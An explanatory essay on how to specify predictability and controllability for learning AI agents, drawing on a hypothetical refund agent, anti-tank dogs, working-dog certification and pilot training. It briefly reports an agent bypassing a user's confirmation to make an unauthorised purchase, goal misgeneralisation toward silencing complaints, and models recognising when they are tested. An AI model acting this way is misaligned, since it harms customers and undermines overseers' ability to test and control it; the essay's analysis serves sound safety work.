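# Predictability and controllability requirements for AI agents that learn and generalise

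## What predictability and controllability mean for an agent that learns

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools, other software or machinery, without a person approving each step. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, distinguished agents from older products in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026). Traditional automation follows rules written in advance and a chatbot mostly produces replies, whereas an agent takes in its surroundings, decides what to do next and does it.

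Before an organisation lets an agent act on its own, it has to decide how predictable and controllable the agent must be. Predictability is how well a specified observer can predict what the agent will do, or whether it will succeed, under specified conditions. Controllability is how reliably an authorised person or outside system (the controller) can observe, stop, correct or take over from the agent, and how much time and other resources that takes. Both are harder to determine for an agent than for a lift or a cash machine, because the agent learned most of its behaviour instead of following rules that someone wrote out.

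In an invented example, an online shop has an agent that handles refunds. The agent reads a customer's message, looks up the order, works out what the shop owes, and then changes the order or pays the customer. It handles 2,000 cases a day and the average payment is 40 pounds, so paying every claim would cost the shop 80,000 pounds a day. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) includes a similar example, in which an agent that processes refund requests sometimes fails to apply the shop's own extended returns period. The CMA holds a business as responsible for its agent's actions as for an employee's. At the start of December 2026, Amazon's cloud business was launching real agents that predict returns and process refunds, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

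### Where the behaviour comes from

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build the models inside such agents. They first run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or other data through a network of simple connected units. Whenever the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its connections, known as weights. Developers then train the model on a narrower set of examples that resemble the intended work, and usually also by reinforcement learning, rewarding outputs they want and penalising ones they don't. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Finally, they add ordinary software that lets the model plan, call tools and reach other systems, and they keep updating it after release.

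Training produces a huge set of numbers, not lines of code such as "if the goods are faulty, pay". An engineer who wants to know what the refund agent will do when a customer sends back one shoe of a pair can't look up the answer. The engineer has to run the agent or infer the answer from what it did in other cases.

That inference depends on generalisation, which is how learned behaviour extends to situations not seen in training. The same report gives the example of a model that has trained on enough 19th-century romantic English poetry to recognise a new poem in that style, and to write one. Learning systems are attractive because they generalise, so the shop doesn't have to list every complaint a customer might make.

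Distribution shift is a difference between the situations an agent trained or tested on and the ones it meets in use. A customer's message in Welsh is a shift for the refund agent if nearly all its training messages were in English. The agent may generalise well enough to handle the message, but current systems tend to perform worse in languages that are rare in their training data and struggle with unfamiliar interfaces, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes. Shifts can also be so small that a person would hardly notice them. For example, an agent may handle "cancel my subscription" correctly but fail on "end my plan", even though the two requests mean the same thing.

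### The anti-tank dogs

A much-repeated story about distribution shift comes from the Second World War, when the Red Army taught dogs to run under enemy tanks with explosives strapped to their backs. *The Use of Combat Anti-Tank Dogs in the Red Army* (Szewczyk, 2026), a study of Soviet archive files and German memoirs, explains that trainers fed the dogs only underneath tanks or tracked tractors, so that hunger would drive them there in battle. In the popular version of the story, the dogs were trained with Soviet tanks, which ran on diesel, while German tanks ran on petrol, so the dogs followed the familiar smell and blew up Soviet tanks instead.

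The diesel story would be a perfect illustration, but the evidence for it is thin. A Soviet engineer's report of July 1941, translated in Tank Archives' *Let Slip the Dogs of War* (2014), describes trials in 1939 and 1940 in which a dog destroyed an MS-1, an obsolete petrol-driven tank. The blogger concludes that the diesel story is false. That goes too far, because the vehicle used at one proving ground doesn't settle what the army's dog units trained on later. In 1942 the Red Army ordered each division to give its dog company a working tank for training, "preferably a captured one" (Tank Archives, *Anti-Tank Dog Instructions*, 2022). The army evidently preferred to train dogs on the kind of tank they would attack, but would accept other tanks.

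Szewczyk quotes the German general Erhard Raus, who passed on secondhand reports that dogs had blown up Soviet tanks several times. According to Raus, the dogs were running from German gunfire and looking for shelter; he didn't mention smell. In a document from about March 1943, the Red Army treated the danger to friendly tanks as serious enough to ban the dogs from any operation alongside its own armour. So the accidents may well have happened, but the explanation that the smell of fuel drew the dogs to the wrong tanks is unsupported.

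The better-documented failure is that the dogs panicked under fire. The Soviet engineer reported that in the trials before the war, every dog carrying a dummy charge dived under a moving tank "without fail". He mentioned no gunfire. In October 1941 a Captain Vinogradsky reported from the front that most of his dogs had come straight back after release and tried to jump into the Soviet trenches, causing six accidents. Nine had run about the field, terrified by the shelling, and perhaps four had exploded near German tanks. Szewczyk takes this report from a website that gives no archive reference, so the numbers deserve some caution, but he also concludes from the wider record that the dogs could not stand explosions and sustained noise. The army's perfect test results came from conditions unlike those in battle.

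The two stories describe different kinds of failure. The terrified dog has lost its skill, while the dog that dives neatly under the wrong tank is still skilled but has the wrong target. The second failure resembles what AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a different goal from the one its makers intended. In the shop, the first failure would be an agent that garbles messages in Welsh. The second would be an agent that has learned to make customers stop complaining, although the shop wanted it to pay them what they were owed. The shop would notice garbled replies within a day or so, but might not notice for months that well-written replies were serving the wrong goal.

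### Four combinations

Predictability and controllability are different properties, but they are easy to confuse because a good machine has both. A script that refunds any order returned within 30 days, refuses all others and has an off switch is predictable and controllable. A buried landmine is predictable, because anyone can say what will happen if a person treads on it, but it isn't controllable, because nobody can recall it. An instructor can't predict what a learner driver will do at the next roundabout, but can control the car with a second brake pedal.

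The anti-tank dog under fire was hardly predictable or controllable. Once the handler had pulled the safety pin and let go, the dog might run at the tank, into a shell crater or home. According to Vinogradsky's report, returning dogs were killed by rifle and machine-gun fire, apparently from their own side. Shooting a dog is a form of control, but it destroys the dog. Sometimes a less drastic method worked. In one German account that Szewczyk reproduces, Soviet soldiers shouted at a dog that was turning back, and it headed for the German vehicles again. Almost any agent can be stopped somehow, so the definition of controllability includes how reliably and quickly it can be done and what must be given up to do it.

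For the refund agent the details are duller, but they have the same shape. Suppose the controller presses stop when the agent has cancelled an order and hasn't yet paid the customer. The agent has stopped, and the customer has neither goods nor money. A useful stop brings the agent to a safe state, meaning a condition in which people can leave it without causing harm or loss of control. It also needs a control point, a place in the system's interface where control can take hold, such as a stop command or a step at which a person approves the payment. A control point on paper is not enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, cite a case in which OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used a web browser, made an unauthorised purchase and bypassed the user's confirmation. (The International Organization for Standardization has its own vocabulary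 for such interventions.)

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour, so as to keep it inside its operating conditions (the tasks, settings, users and permissions for which someone has approved it). The paper endorses the view that predictability is a prerequisite for effective human control. This seems too strong as a general claim, but it is right at the shop's scale. The driving instructor manages without predictability because he has one pupil, watches all the time and can brake within a second or so. If a person needed three minutes to check each of the shop's 2,000 daily cases, the checks would take 100 hours a day, or the full shifts of twelve or thirteen people, and there would be little point in having the agent. The controller therefore has to choose which cases to check, and a sensible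 choice depends on predicting where the agent will go wrong.

The agent's speed also matters. If the cases arrive evenly around the clock, it finishes one every 43 seconds. A fault that staff take an hour to notice and stop will affect about 83 customers and, if every case ends in a payment, involve about 3,300 pounds.

### Neither property is accuracy

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates the difference with six imaginary self-driving systems that have the same average performance, 62.5%, but differ in how easily a passenger can predict when they will do well. System A's performance depends on how winding the road is, and system B's depends on the fog, so a passenger can tell when not to rely on them by looking at the map or out of the window. For two more systems, the passenger has to consider both the road and the fog together. The remaining two follow a complicated pattern,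 if they follow one at all.

Making the refund agent's errors predictable would save the shop money. Suppose two versions of the agent each get 20 of 2,000 cases wrong. Most buyers comparing test scores would see no difference between them, because both are 99% accurate. But one version makes mistakes only on orders paid for partly with a gift card, so the shop can send those orders to a person and have almost no errors left. The other version's errors follow no pattern, so the shop can find them only by checking every case or waiting for complaints.

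Better models don't automatically close this gap. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that large gains in capability over about two years of releases had brought only small gains in reliability. They divided reliability into four parts, including consistency, which is how similar an agent's results and actions are when it repeats the same task. Consistency helps with prediction but isn't the same as predictability. The gift-card version of the refund agent could be consistent and wrong every time. An agent that approves a certain kind of claim on half its runs is inconsistent, but an observer who knows that rate can forecast the week's payments fairly well, though not what any one customer will get.

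Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether the agent itself can recognise when it is likely to fail. Part of this is calibration, the agreement between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. If the refund agent attaches 80% confidence to a batch of decisions, about 80% of them should be correct. Here the agent predicts its own behaviour, but an engineer with a list of past failures could also predict it, as could a second program that estimates the chance of success before the agent starts. The agent could be badly overconfident about gift cards even though the engineer knows it often gets them wrong. A requirement that the agent be predictable is therefore seriously incomplete unless it specifies who or what must be able to predict the agent's behaviour.

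Controllability is even less closely related to accuracy. None of the four parts (consistency, robustness, predictability and safety) measures whether a person can stop the agent halfway through a task. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory, and these come closer to measuring this. An agent that is right 99.9% of the time but can't be interrupted may be worse to own than one that is right 97% of the time and stops on command, depending on what happens when each is wrong.

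### Nor is it having good aims

If a shop trains its agent by rewarding it for keeping money, the agent could learn to reject every claim that lacks a photograph. Staff could predict its decisions and switch it off, but it would still cheat customers. Conversely, the CMA notes in *Agentic AI and consumers* that even a "faithful" agent, one that serves its user's interests, can make errors such as fabricating information. Rabanser and colleagues do not measure an agent's values.

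An observer who knew what goal the refund agent had learned in training could predict a good deal about how it would handle a new kind of case. But past behaviour can fit several goals equally well. An agent that aims to pay customers what they are owed will make the same decisions as one that aims to stop them complaining, as long as the customers who complain are the ones with a good claim.

Trained animals and people present the same difficulty as AI agents that learn, because they also learn, act where nobody is watching and have to be reliable under stress. *Analogies in War* (2016), a Duck of Minerva blog essay about the dolphins and sea lions that hunt mines for the US Navy, places weapons that learn "closer to the dolphin than they are to the landmine" and proposes training and certifying them accordingly.

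## How working dogs and pilots are tested, and whether the tests predict their work

Armies, police forces and security firms have certified working dogs for decades, and several publish their rules. Detection dogs search for explosives or drugs and signal a find, usually by sitting or lying down beside it. Patrol dogs guard sites, look for hidden people and, on command, chase and bite them. The rules contain six criteria that might be borrowed for AI agents, numbered in the headings below.

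Most of the current figures come from two American documents. The Department of the Air Force's *Military Working Dog Program* (2022) is an instruction that air force units must follow. The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (2021), usually called Standard 092, is a voluntary standard from an offshoot of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences.

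### 1. Detection accuracy and false alerts

The Department of the Air Force requires an explosives dog to reach 95% accuracy and a drug dog 90%. The examiner must run at least two trials with each odour the dog knows, plus one search with nothing hidden. The Department authorises training on nine explosives, so a dog that knows them all faces at least 18 hidden samples. If accuracy means the share of samples found, a dog that misses one of 18 scores 94.4% and fails.

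In everyday training the same dog needs only 50% accuracy on each odour. The threshold is low so that handlers can set hard exercises without harming the dog's certification score. This seems sensible, because a dog that finds everything in training probably isn't learning much.

A detection test needs a limit on false alerts as well as a pass mark for finds, because a dog that alerted to every suitcase would find every bomb. Similarly, a refund agent that rejected every claim would stop every fraudulent one. The AAFS Standards Board requires a team to alert to at least 90% of the hidden explosives and allows false alerts at no more than 10%. An older US Navy manual, *Military Working Dogs*, sets the false-alert limit at 4% and requires at least ten trials with each odour. It also requires a 95% find rate for each explosive, so a dog given exactly ten trials must find all ten, but ten finds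 in a row are still weak evidence that a dog is 95% reliable.

In a single-blind test, the examiner knows where the explosives are but the handler doesn't. In a double-blind test, neither they nor anyone else with the dog knows. The AAFS Standards Board requires at least single-blind testing throughout, and recommends double-blind testing for one part of the certification and again every six months. The examiner can't be someone who routinely trains the team, and the samples shouldn't be ones the team has trained with.

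In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (2011), Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer showed why blinding matters. They had 18 teams search areas that contained no drugs or explosives, and told the handlers that paper marked the location of a scent in some of these areas. The handlers reported 225 alerts, all of them wrong. In the areas with paper, they reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. Either the handlers had unwittingly cued their dogs or they had seen alerts that weren't there. The experiment couldn't distinguish between the two, but a blind test guards against both.

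### 2. Obedience under gunfire and distraction

The Department of the Air Force treats tolerance of gunfire as a critical task for a dog, like sitting, staying and walking to heel. The handler and a second person each fire at least six rounds while the dog does its exercises. The dog may bark, slouch or tuck its tail, but it fails if it tries to flee or to bite the weapon, the handler or a bystander. In the obedience exercises, it has to respond to commands from 50 feet away with no more than one correction for every five commands, and hold a position for three minutes.

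A dog that fails its attack exercises may still search for explosives. A dog that fails at gunfire is not allowed to work at all until it has retrained, and if it still can't pass after 120 days, its unit starts removing it from service. A dog that bolts at a loud noise is no use for searching luggage either, so this strict rule makes sense even for dogs with that job.

Police dog tests vary in how they use gunfire. The California Narcotic Canine Association's *Patrol Certification Standards* (2018) require only two blank rounds from a handgun, with the dog on a leash. The test used by the USPCA, an association of American police-dog handlers, includes a chase under gunfire. *SWAT Dog Training Manual* (Nope, 2011), a Utah text for dogs that work with armed police units, lists gunfire, tolerance of pain and sociability as skills that a dog either passes or fails.

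None of these tests resembles the shelling that terrified the Red Army's anti-tank dogs, so a dog that tolerates a dozen rounds of small-arms fire might still panic under shelling. For detection dogs, the AAFS Standards Board wants regular training amid more ordinary distractions, such as traffic, sirens, children playing and loudspeaker announcements.

### 3. Calling off an attack and releasing a bite

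A handler can't physically restrain a patrol dog that is 20 metres away and running, so the tests include stopping it with a spoken command. In the Department of the Air Force's "stand-off" exercise, the handler sends the dog to bite an intruder, then shouts "OUT" during the chase. The dog must not bite, whatever the intruder does. In the California Narcotic Canine Association's test, the examiner waits until the dog is in full pursuit or has passed a marker, then tells the handler to call it off. Any contact with the decoy is a failure. In the test used by the City of Folsom, also in California, the handler calls the dog off when it is halfway to the decoy.

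Another exercise tests whether the dog releases a bite on command. In the California Narcotic Canine Association's version, the dog has five seconds to let go. The handler may repeat the command any number of times in those five seconds, but the dog fails if it lets go and then bites again. The dog may wear an electronic collar, but the handler may not use it, so the exercise tests whether the handler's voice alone is enough. Nope lists releasing a person and disengaging on command as critical behaviours, along with an override command, a tactical release and an emergency release.

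Nearly all American police-dog bodies seem to have these requirements. A commenter on the AAFS Standards Board's draft standard for patrol dogs complained that it followed one organisation's rules too closely, and wrote that the one thing all the national organisations shared was "the recall and the bite release".

A dog that never attacked anyone would pass every call-off test, so the Air Force also requires the dog to chase, bite and hold an intruder for at least ten seconds, and not to let go until the handler tells it to. If the dog fails any critical part of the attack exercises, the squadron commander must order in writing that nobody release it to use force until it has retrained and passed.

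### 4. Certifying dog and handler as a pair

The AAFS Standards Board certifies each handler and dog as a pair, so a handler who works with two dogs has to pass twice. The Home Office's *National Canine Training and Accreditation Scheme* (2021), which sets the rules for private explosives dogs in Britain, also requires a dog and handler to work only as an accredited team, on the grounds that every dog is unique and its handler has to understand its temperament and ways of working.

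The dog smells the explosive, but the handler decides where it searches, notices the change in its behaviour and says whether there is a bomb. If the handler misreads a good dog, the pair will miss explosives. Because the dog never works alone, testing it alone would not measure how well the pair does the job.

### 5. Retesting

A certificate under Standard 092 is valid for a year. The Department of the Air Force retests detection dogs at least every 180 days, and the dogs must repeat a certification demonstration every year in front of the commander who authorises searches or that commander's delegate.

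A dog must be recertified early if it gets a new handler or goes 30 days without training on every odour it is certified for. The kennel must also retest it if there is any reason to suspect that its ability has dropped significantly. The older Navy manual, *Military Working Dogs*, also requires recertification when a new commanding officer arrives, although this changes only who is vouching for the dog.

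These rules are based on the assumption that skill decays. The Department of the Army's *Military Working Dog Program* (1993) warns that a dog can lose skills it doesn't practise. Standard 092 requires at least 16 hours of training a month. A team that fails its certification must complete a written plan for correcting the fault before it can try again.

### 6. Training records

An Air Force dog handler fills in a record every duty day, and the kennel master, who runs the unit's dog section, signs it at the end of the month. The dog's service record stays with it throughout its career. Every quarter the kennel master writes a summary of each certified detection team's reliability in training and in actual searches.

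The AAFS Standards Board specifies that the record of a test includes the type and size of the area, the weather, the kind and amount of explosive, how the examiner concealed it, how long it had been there before the search, whether the test was single-blind or double-blind, and any faults. A later reader can therefore see the conditions behind a score. The Home Office also wants records of bites and other incidents, protected against unauthorised changes or deletions.

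Training records and test results can be checked against each other. The Department of the Air Force uses its detection tests to verify that training records are accurate, which is an unusual purpose for such tests. If a dog has a year of excellent entries but a poor test result, it may have had a bad day, or its handler may have overstated its performance in the record.

### Whether a pass predicts good searching

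In a real search, nobody has a record of what is hidden where to check the dog's responses against. If a dog walks past a bomb that never goes off, nobody learns of the miss. If it alerts at an empty locker, it may have made a mistake, or it may have smelt something removed an hour earlier. The AAFS Standards Board accepts that nobody can tell these two apart in the field. People still rely on certificates. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), for example, the US Supreme Court allowed judges to presume that a certified dog's alert justifies a search unless other evidence contradicts it.

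To measure misses, researchers have to hide the explosives themselves. *Explosive detection canines in the field* (Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues, 2025) reports three such trials with 56 working teams from police forces, government bodies and private companies. The trials took place between July 2024 and May 2025 in an office building, a university and a prison. Each lasted two full days, although not every team attended both days.

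The teams did the searches in Standard 092 (rooms, parcels, luggage, vehicles and a line of 24 boxes) and a set of scenarios meant to resemble real jobs. In one scenario, eight people stood with their baggage, and one bag held a pressure cooker containing explosives. In another, the teams searched a pile of cardboard boxes that contained a eucalyptus and rosemary spray but no explosive. An outdoor search included the remains of a Chinese takeaway as a distraction.

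The dogs' job was to find explosives in real places. Two teams left after the first morning, and none of the other 54 reached the pass mark. The best team found 88% of the hidden explosives in the Standard 092 searches, with 6% false alerts. Seven more teams found over 70%, and 15 found less than 35%.

Scores on the two kinds of search tended to go together. The eight best teams averaged 79% on the standard searches and 86% on the realistic ones, where four of the eight found everything. Weak teams were mostly weak at both. Two teams were clear exceptions, finding between 36% and 50% of the explosives in the standard searches but 80% and 100% in the realistic ones.

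Karpinsky and colleagues' trial shows that the standard's test ranks teams in roughly the same order as a more realistic test does. They conclude that meeting the standard's criteria may predict success in operations, but no team met them, so the trial can't show how teams that pass go on to perform. Even a team that attended both days met at most seven hidden explosives in the realistic scenarios, so one lucky find could raise its score by 14 percentage points. The same organisers ran both kinds of search at the same sites on the same days, and the assessors knew where the explosives were.

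It's also hard to say how much of the failure was due to the dogs. Four of the six explosives are difficult or expensive to obtain, and some teams may encounter them only once or twice a year, when another organisation hosts their certification. The days were long, and in the first trial the temperature was above 32°C. The trial allowed three minutes for room searches, whereas Standard 092 would allow up to 18 minutes for a room of 1,200 square feet. But the teams had ten minutes to search ten parcels, five times the standard's limit, and still found this hard.

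The second trial shows why a limit on false alerts is needed. Its teams found the most explosives but also had the most false alerts, 13% in the standard searches and 15% in the realistic ones. A score based only on finds would not have reflected those false alerts. Karpinsky and colleagues suspect that these teams were readier to call an alert, and not necessarily better at telling explosives from other things. That may be a good trade-off in a bomb search, since evacuating a building for nothing does much less harm than missing a bomb.

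### Rare targets and familiar places

A dog's alerts are more likely to be right in a certification test than in an airport, because explosives are much more common in the test. Suppose a dog alerts to 90% of the bags that contain explosives and 10% of the bags that don't. In a test with two bombs among ten bags, it would average 1.8 correct alerts and 0.8 false ones, so about 69% of its alerts would be right. In an airport with one bomb among 100,000 bags, the same dog would give about 10,000 false alerts and have a 90% chance of finding the bomb.

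That calculation assumes that a dog keeps searching the same way when it finds nothing, but dogs don't. Gazit, Goldblatt and Terkel tested seven highly trained explosives dogs in *The role of context specificity in learning* (2005). Every day the dogs searched two very similar paths, path A with five hidden charges and path B with none. Within a few days they were searching path B noticeably less hard, while their work on path A stayed the same.

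The researchers then had the dogs search only path B, hiding one charge there every fourth day. The dogs were much less likely to find it than on path A. To test whether rarity alone explained this, the researchers took the dogs to a new but similar path, C, and hid charges there just as rarely. The dogs searched harder and found more on path C than on path B. Their poor performance on path B was therefore due mainly to what they had learned about that path.

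The dogs didn't regain their usual keenness on path B even after the researchers hid a charge there in each of 12 daily sessions. Seven dogs is a small group, but the comparison with path C makes the result fairly convincing. This is a problem for anyone who guards the same explosive-free building every day, because their dog could get full marks in its yearly test elsewhere and still perform worst in the building where it works.

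Porritt and colleagues (2015), in *Performance decline by search dogs in repetitive tasks, and mitigation strategies*, found that dogs' performance declined over repeated searches in which they found nothing. Training the dogs to recognise a harmless odour as an additional target, then giving them that odour to find during searches, helped maintain their performance. This remedy is practical because a handler can plant a harmless sample in an airport far more easily than a live explosive.

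Training can also prepare dogs directly for rare targets. When DeChant and colleagues (2023) tested 23 operational dogs on searches with rare targets, the dogs were only 67% accurate. After training, accuracy was 93% for dogs that had practised with rare targets and 82% for the comparison group. This difference matters a good deal because it means 7 errors in every hundred rather than 18.

In *Insights from the field*, Sucher, Medrano and colleagues (2026) surveyed handlers of explosives dogs in 29 American states and interviewed others at trials of Standard 092. Handlers said the format of tests differed from their work in the field, and they wanted practice that resembled that work, with complicated surroundings, distractions and few targets. Of the survey's respondents, 92% said they had to hold some certificate, but only 14% had certified their dog under Standard 092. The researchers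 recruited respondents through social media and dog associations, so the survey probably reached the more engaged handlers.

### New mixtures and sealed boxes

A dog that has learned to recognise one sample of an explosive may not recognise another. Lazarowski, Foster and colleagues (2015) trained 15 Labradors to pick out pure ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that bomb-makers mix with other materials, and then tested them on versions they hadn't encountered. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The dogs chose correctly 67% of the time with fertiliser-grade ammonium nitrate, 69% with a mixture of ammonium nitrate and flaked aluminium, and 73% with ammonium nitrate in soil from Iraq.

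The averages hide the fact that about a third of the dogs did no better than chance with the aluminium mixture. It still contained ammonium nitrate, but apparently smelled different to those dogs. All 15 dogs had learned to detect the pure chemical, so a certificate that said "detects ammonium nitrate" would be true in that sense, but dangerously wrong about some of them in the field.

More varied training helps here too. In *Odor mixture training enhances dogs' olfactory detection of Home-Made Explosive precursors* (2018), Hall and Wynne found that dogs detected ammonium nitrate in mixtures better after training on mixtures than after training only on the pure chemical. Karpinsky and colleagues recommend training with several different samples of each explosive for the same reason. Standard 092 already requires trainers to vary the amount of explosive, the hiding places and the distractions.

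The way an explosive is packaged can affect detection as much as its chemistry does. In the first of the three trials, the organisers filled the parcels with packing material and office supplies and taped them shut. On the first day, the 20 teams had only one success (5%) in finding one of the explosives in these boxes. Many handlers said that they didn't normally train with closed boxes, although a real bomber would presumably use one.

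The next day 12 teams searched for the same explosive in taped parcels and found it 67% of the time. At the second site, ten teams searched boxes with folded flaps, no tape and no extra packing, and found the explosive 70% of the time on the first day and 100% on the second. These figures don't measure the effect of tape exactly, because the sites differed in other ways and fewer teams searched on the second day of the first trial. But the dogs' sense of smell can't have improved thirteenfold overnight, so the teams could evidently already do the task and just needed a little practice in the new conditions.

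Practice didn't always help, though. In the third trial, the detection rate for a different explosive fell from 92% on the first day to 35% on the second. Karpinsky and colleagues didn't measure tiredness or motivation, so they can't explain the fall. They mention an earlier experiment with dogs on a treadmill, in which accuracy on weak odours dropped from about 87% to below 45% after moderate exercise. A dog that passes a test in the morning may therefore perform worse by late afternoon.

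The false alerts suggest another way in which training shapes a dog. The dogs alerted most often to Sharpie marker pens, which trainers use to label their samples, and anti-static bags, which they use to store explosives. Some dogs had perhaps learned that the smell of a marker pen meant a reward, because the two had so often come together in training. Such a dog would score well by responding to the pen's smell in a test that used the trainers' own labelled samples and no distractors. The AAFS Standards Board recommends planting clean bags, gloves and containers in searches to catch this mistake.

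### Airline pilots and unexpected emergencies

Airline pilots go through a similar cycle of training and testing. They regularly return to a flight simulator, where an examiner takes them through emergencies too dangerous to practise in the air. The pilots are familiar with the list of emergencies and with how each one usually begins.

Casner, Geven and Williams examined the effect of that familiarity on 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots faced three emergencies that every airline pilot has to practise: a stall, in which the wings lose lift; a sudden change of wind near the ground; and an engine failure during take-off. They faced each one in the form they knew from training and in a less predictable form, closer to how it might happen on a real flight.

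In the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and much alike. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly from one pilot to the next. These were qualified people facing problems that they had practised many times, so lack of skill is a poor explanation. Routine training had given them plenty of practice in carrying out the right response, and little in noticing what was wrong and choosing a response. An examiner who saw only the familiar form would have concluded that all 18 were reliable and consistent. (Some AI models can tell when they are being tested; a pilot at a routine check has no need to, because the check is in the diary.)

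The gap may be wider on real flights than in this experiment. Pilots in a simulator know that something is likely to go wrong, even if they don't know what. On an ordinary flight, they have good reason to expect that nothing will, much like the dogs on path B.

In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues tested whether varied, unpredictable training helps pilots handle surprises. Twenty pilots practised dealing with faults that made a simulated aircraft hard to control. One group trained on varied faults that came unpredictably, and the other trained in a predictable way with little variation. When both groups later faced a new problem without warning, the pilots from the varied training were better at applying what they had learned. With about ten pilots in each group, the experiment gives only a rough idea of the size of the benefit, but the comparison is fair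 because both groups had practised and differed mainly in how they did so.

Trainers and examiners can expose a pilot, a soldier or a dog to one or two sources of stress, but the job will involve others. In *Does Stress Training Generalize to Novel Settings?* (2001), Driskell, Johnston and Salas trained people to work under one source of stress and found that the benefits lasted both when the source of stress changed and when the task changed.

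Stress training of this kind carried over much better than the pilots' and dogs' skills did. This may be because it explains to people how stress is likely to affect them and has them practise ways of coping beforehand, which may help under many sorts of stress. Recognising a stall without warning, or ammonium nitrate mixed with aluminium, depends on more specific knowledge. The result is encouraging about composure, but it is little evidence about judgement, because the laboratory tasks were much simpler than flying an airliner. It also may not apply to dogs, which can't understand the explanation.

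Both dogs and pilots performed best in the conditions they had trained in. Varied practice and practice with rare or unannounced events helped them do well in a wider range of conditions. The evidence that performance drops in unfamiliar conditions is stronger than the evidence for any particular way of preventing the drop. The latter comes mostly from small groups in laboratories and simulators. The safest course for an examiner is to make the test as much like the job as possible, including the long stretches in which nothing happens.

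## Writing a predictability requirement

Standard 092 sets a pass mark for a dog's finds and a limit on its false alerts in a specified kind of search, rather than requiring the dog to be "predictable". If a shop writes "the refund agent must be predictable", no test result could show that the agent had failed. A usable requirement specifies who has to make the prediction, what they have to predict, how far ahead, and how often they may be wrong.

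### Who predicts what, and how far ahead

A customer wants to know whether the shop will pay a particular claim. The operator, who runs the agent day to day, wants to know which of tomorrow's cases staff should check. An assessor deciding whether to approve the agent wants to know whether its error rate will stay under some limit for the next year. An agent could meet the assessor's requirement even if no customer could predict the decision on their own claim.

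The prediction can be about each action ("It will look up the order, then the returns policy, then the courier's record"), the outcome ("The customer will get what the policy allows"), or only a limit that the agent won't cross ("It will never pay out more than the order cost"). The limit is the easiest to predict, since the shop can set its payment software to refuse larger sums.

Totals are easier to predict than single cases. If the agent gets 1% of its 2,000 daily cases wrong and the errors are independent, the operator can expect between 11 and 29 errors on roughly 19 days in 20. That range is good enough for budgeting, but it doesn't show which customers will be affected. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because one badly worded change to the returns policy could cause a hundred errors in a morning.

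*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes predictors that work before the system runs from those that also use its output before anyone acts on it. Seeing the output makes prediction easier, but in the shop it helps only if the agent has to wait between deciding on a refund and paying it. The choice of predictor therefore affects how engineers build the agent.

People, the agent itself or a separate program could make the predictions, but people are a weaker choice than they seem. Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose results *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* summarises, found that how difficult people think a question is predicts well whether a language model will get it wrong. But people made poor use of difficulty when they had to spot the model's errors.

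In an earlier experiment, Zhou and colleagues (2022) compared a small separate program with GPT-3's own confidence as ways to predict whether versions of that language model would succeed at reformatting data. By rejecting tasks to which the program gave less than a 1% chance of success, they avoided 46% of the failures and lost only 1.5% of the correct answers. GPT-3's own confidence was a slightly better predictor, but obtaining it requires running the model, whereas the separate program can reject a task beforehand. GPT-3 is now very old, so the exact figures matter less than this practical difference. Another drawback of relying on the agent's own confidence is that training it to forecast its own success may make it worse at the task.

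### A formula for unpredictability

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds the choice of predictor into its definition. In a simplified notation, the unpredictability of an agent is

$$Q=\min_{\hat p\,\in F_b}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat p, v)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the result of a case (1 if the agent handled it correctly, 0 if it didn't), $\hat p$ is a predictor's forecast, and $S$ is the penalty for a bad forecast. $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the cases that the agent meets. $F_b$ is the set of predictors that someone can build within a budget $b$ of data, computing power or other resources, and "min" picks the best of them. So $Q$ is the average penalty that remains even with the best predictor in $F_b$. A common choice for $S$ is the squared difference between forecast and result, known as the Brier score.

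The version of the refund agent whose 20 daily errors all involve gift cards might handle 25 gift-card orders a day. A predictor given only the overall accuracy forecasts a 99% chance of a correct decision in every case, and its average penalty is 0.0099. A predictor also given the payment method forecasts 100% for ordinary orders and 20% for gift-card orders, which cuts the penalty to 0.002. If the 20 errors followed no pattern, knowing the payment method would not lower the penalty. The agent can therefore be predictable to an engineer with access to the payment records but not to a customer.

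Some unpredictability may remain no matter how large the budget is. If an agent succeeds at a task on a random 70% of its runs, the best possible forecast is 0.7 every time, and the average penalty is 0.21.

An agent that gets every case wrong has a $Q$ of zero, just like one that gets every case right, so a useless agent could meet a requirement for predictability alone. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* deals with this by looking for the agent's "validity envelope", the largest part of the operating conditions in which the agent's expected performance reaches a chosen minimum and the predictor's penalty stays below a chosen maximum. For the shop, the envelope might be orders under 200 pounds, in English, with no gift card. Raising the minimum performance makes the envelope smaller and sends more work to staff.

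The paper recommends that developers and users put predictability ahead of performance. Its example is the Animal AI Olympics, a contest in which AI agents navigated simulated spaces. An entrant called Sparklemotion was more accurate than one called Juohmaru but much less predictable, so some users might reasonably prefer Juohmaru.

The shop might prefer an agent that makes more errors if it can predict them. Suppose one agent gets 60 cases a day wrong, all of them among 100 cases that the shop can identify beforehand. Staff can handle those 100 themselves in five hours, at three minutes a case, which leaves no errors. A more accurate agent that makes 20 errors a day with no pattern leaves 20 customers with the wrong result. But the first agent is the better choice only because the shop has staff to take the difficult cases. A delivery drone still has to land even when it will probably misjudge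 the landing, so improving its landings is more useful than predicting its errors.

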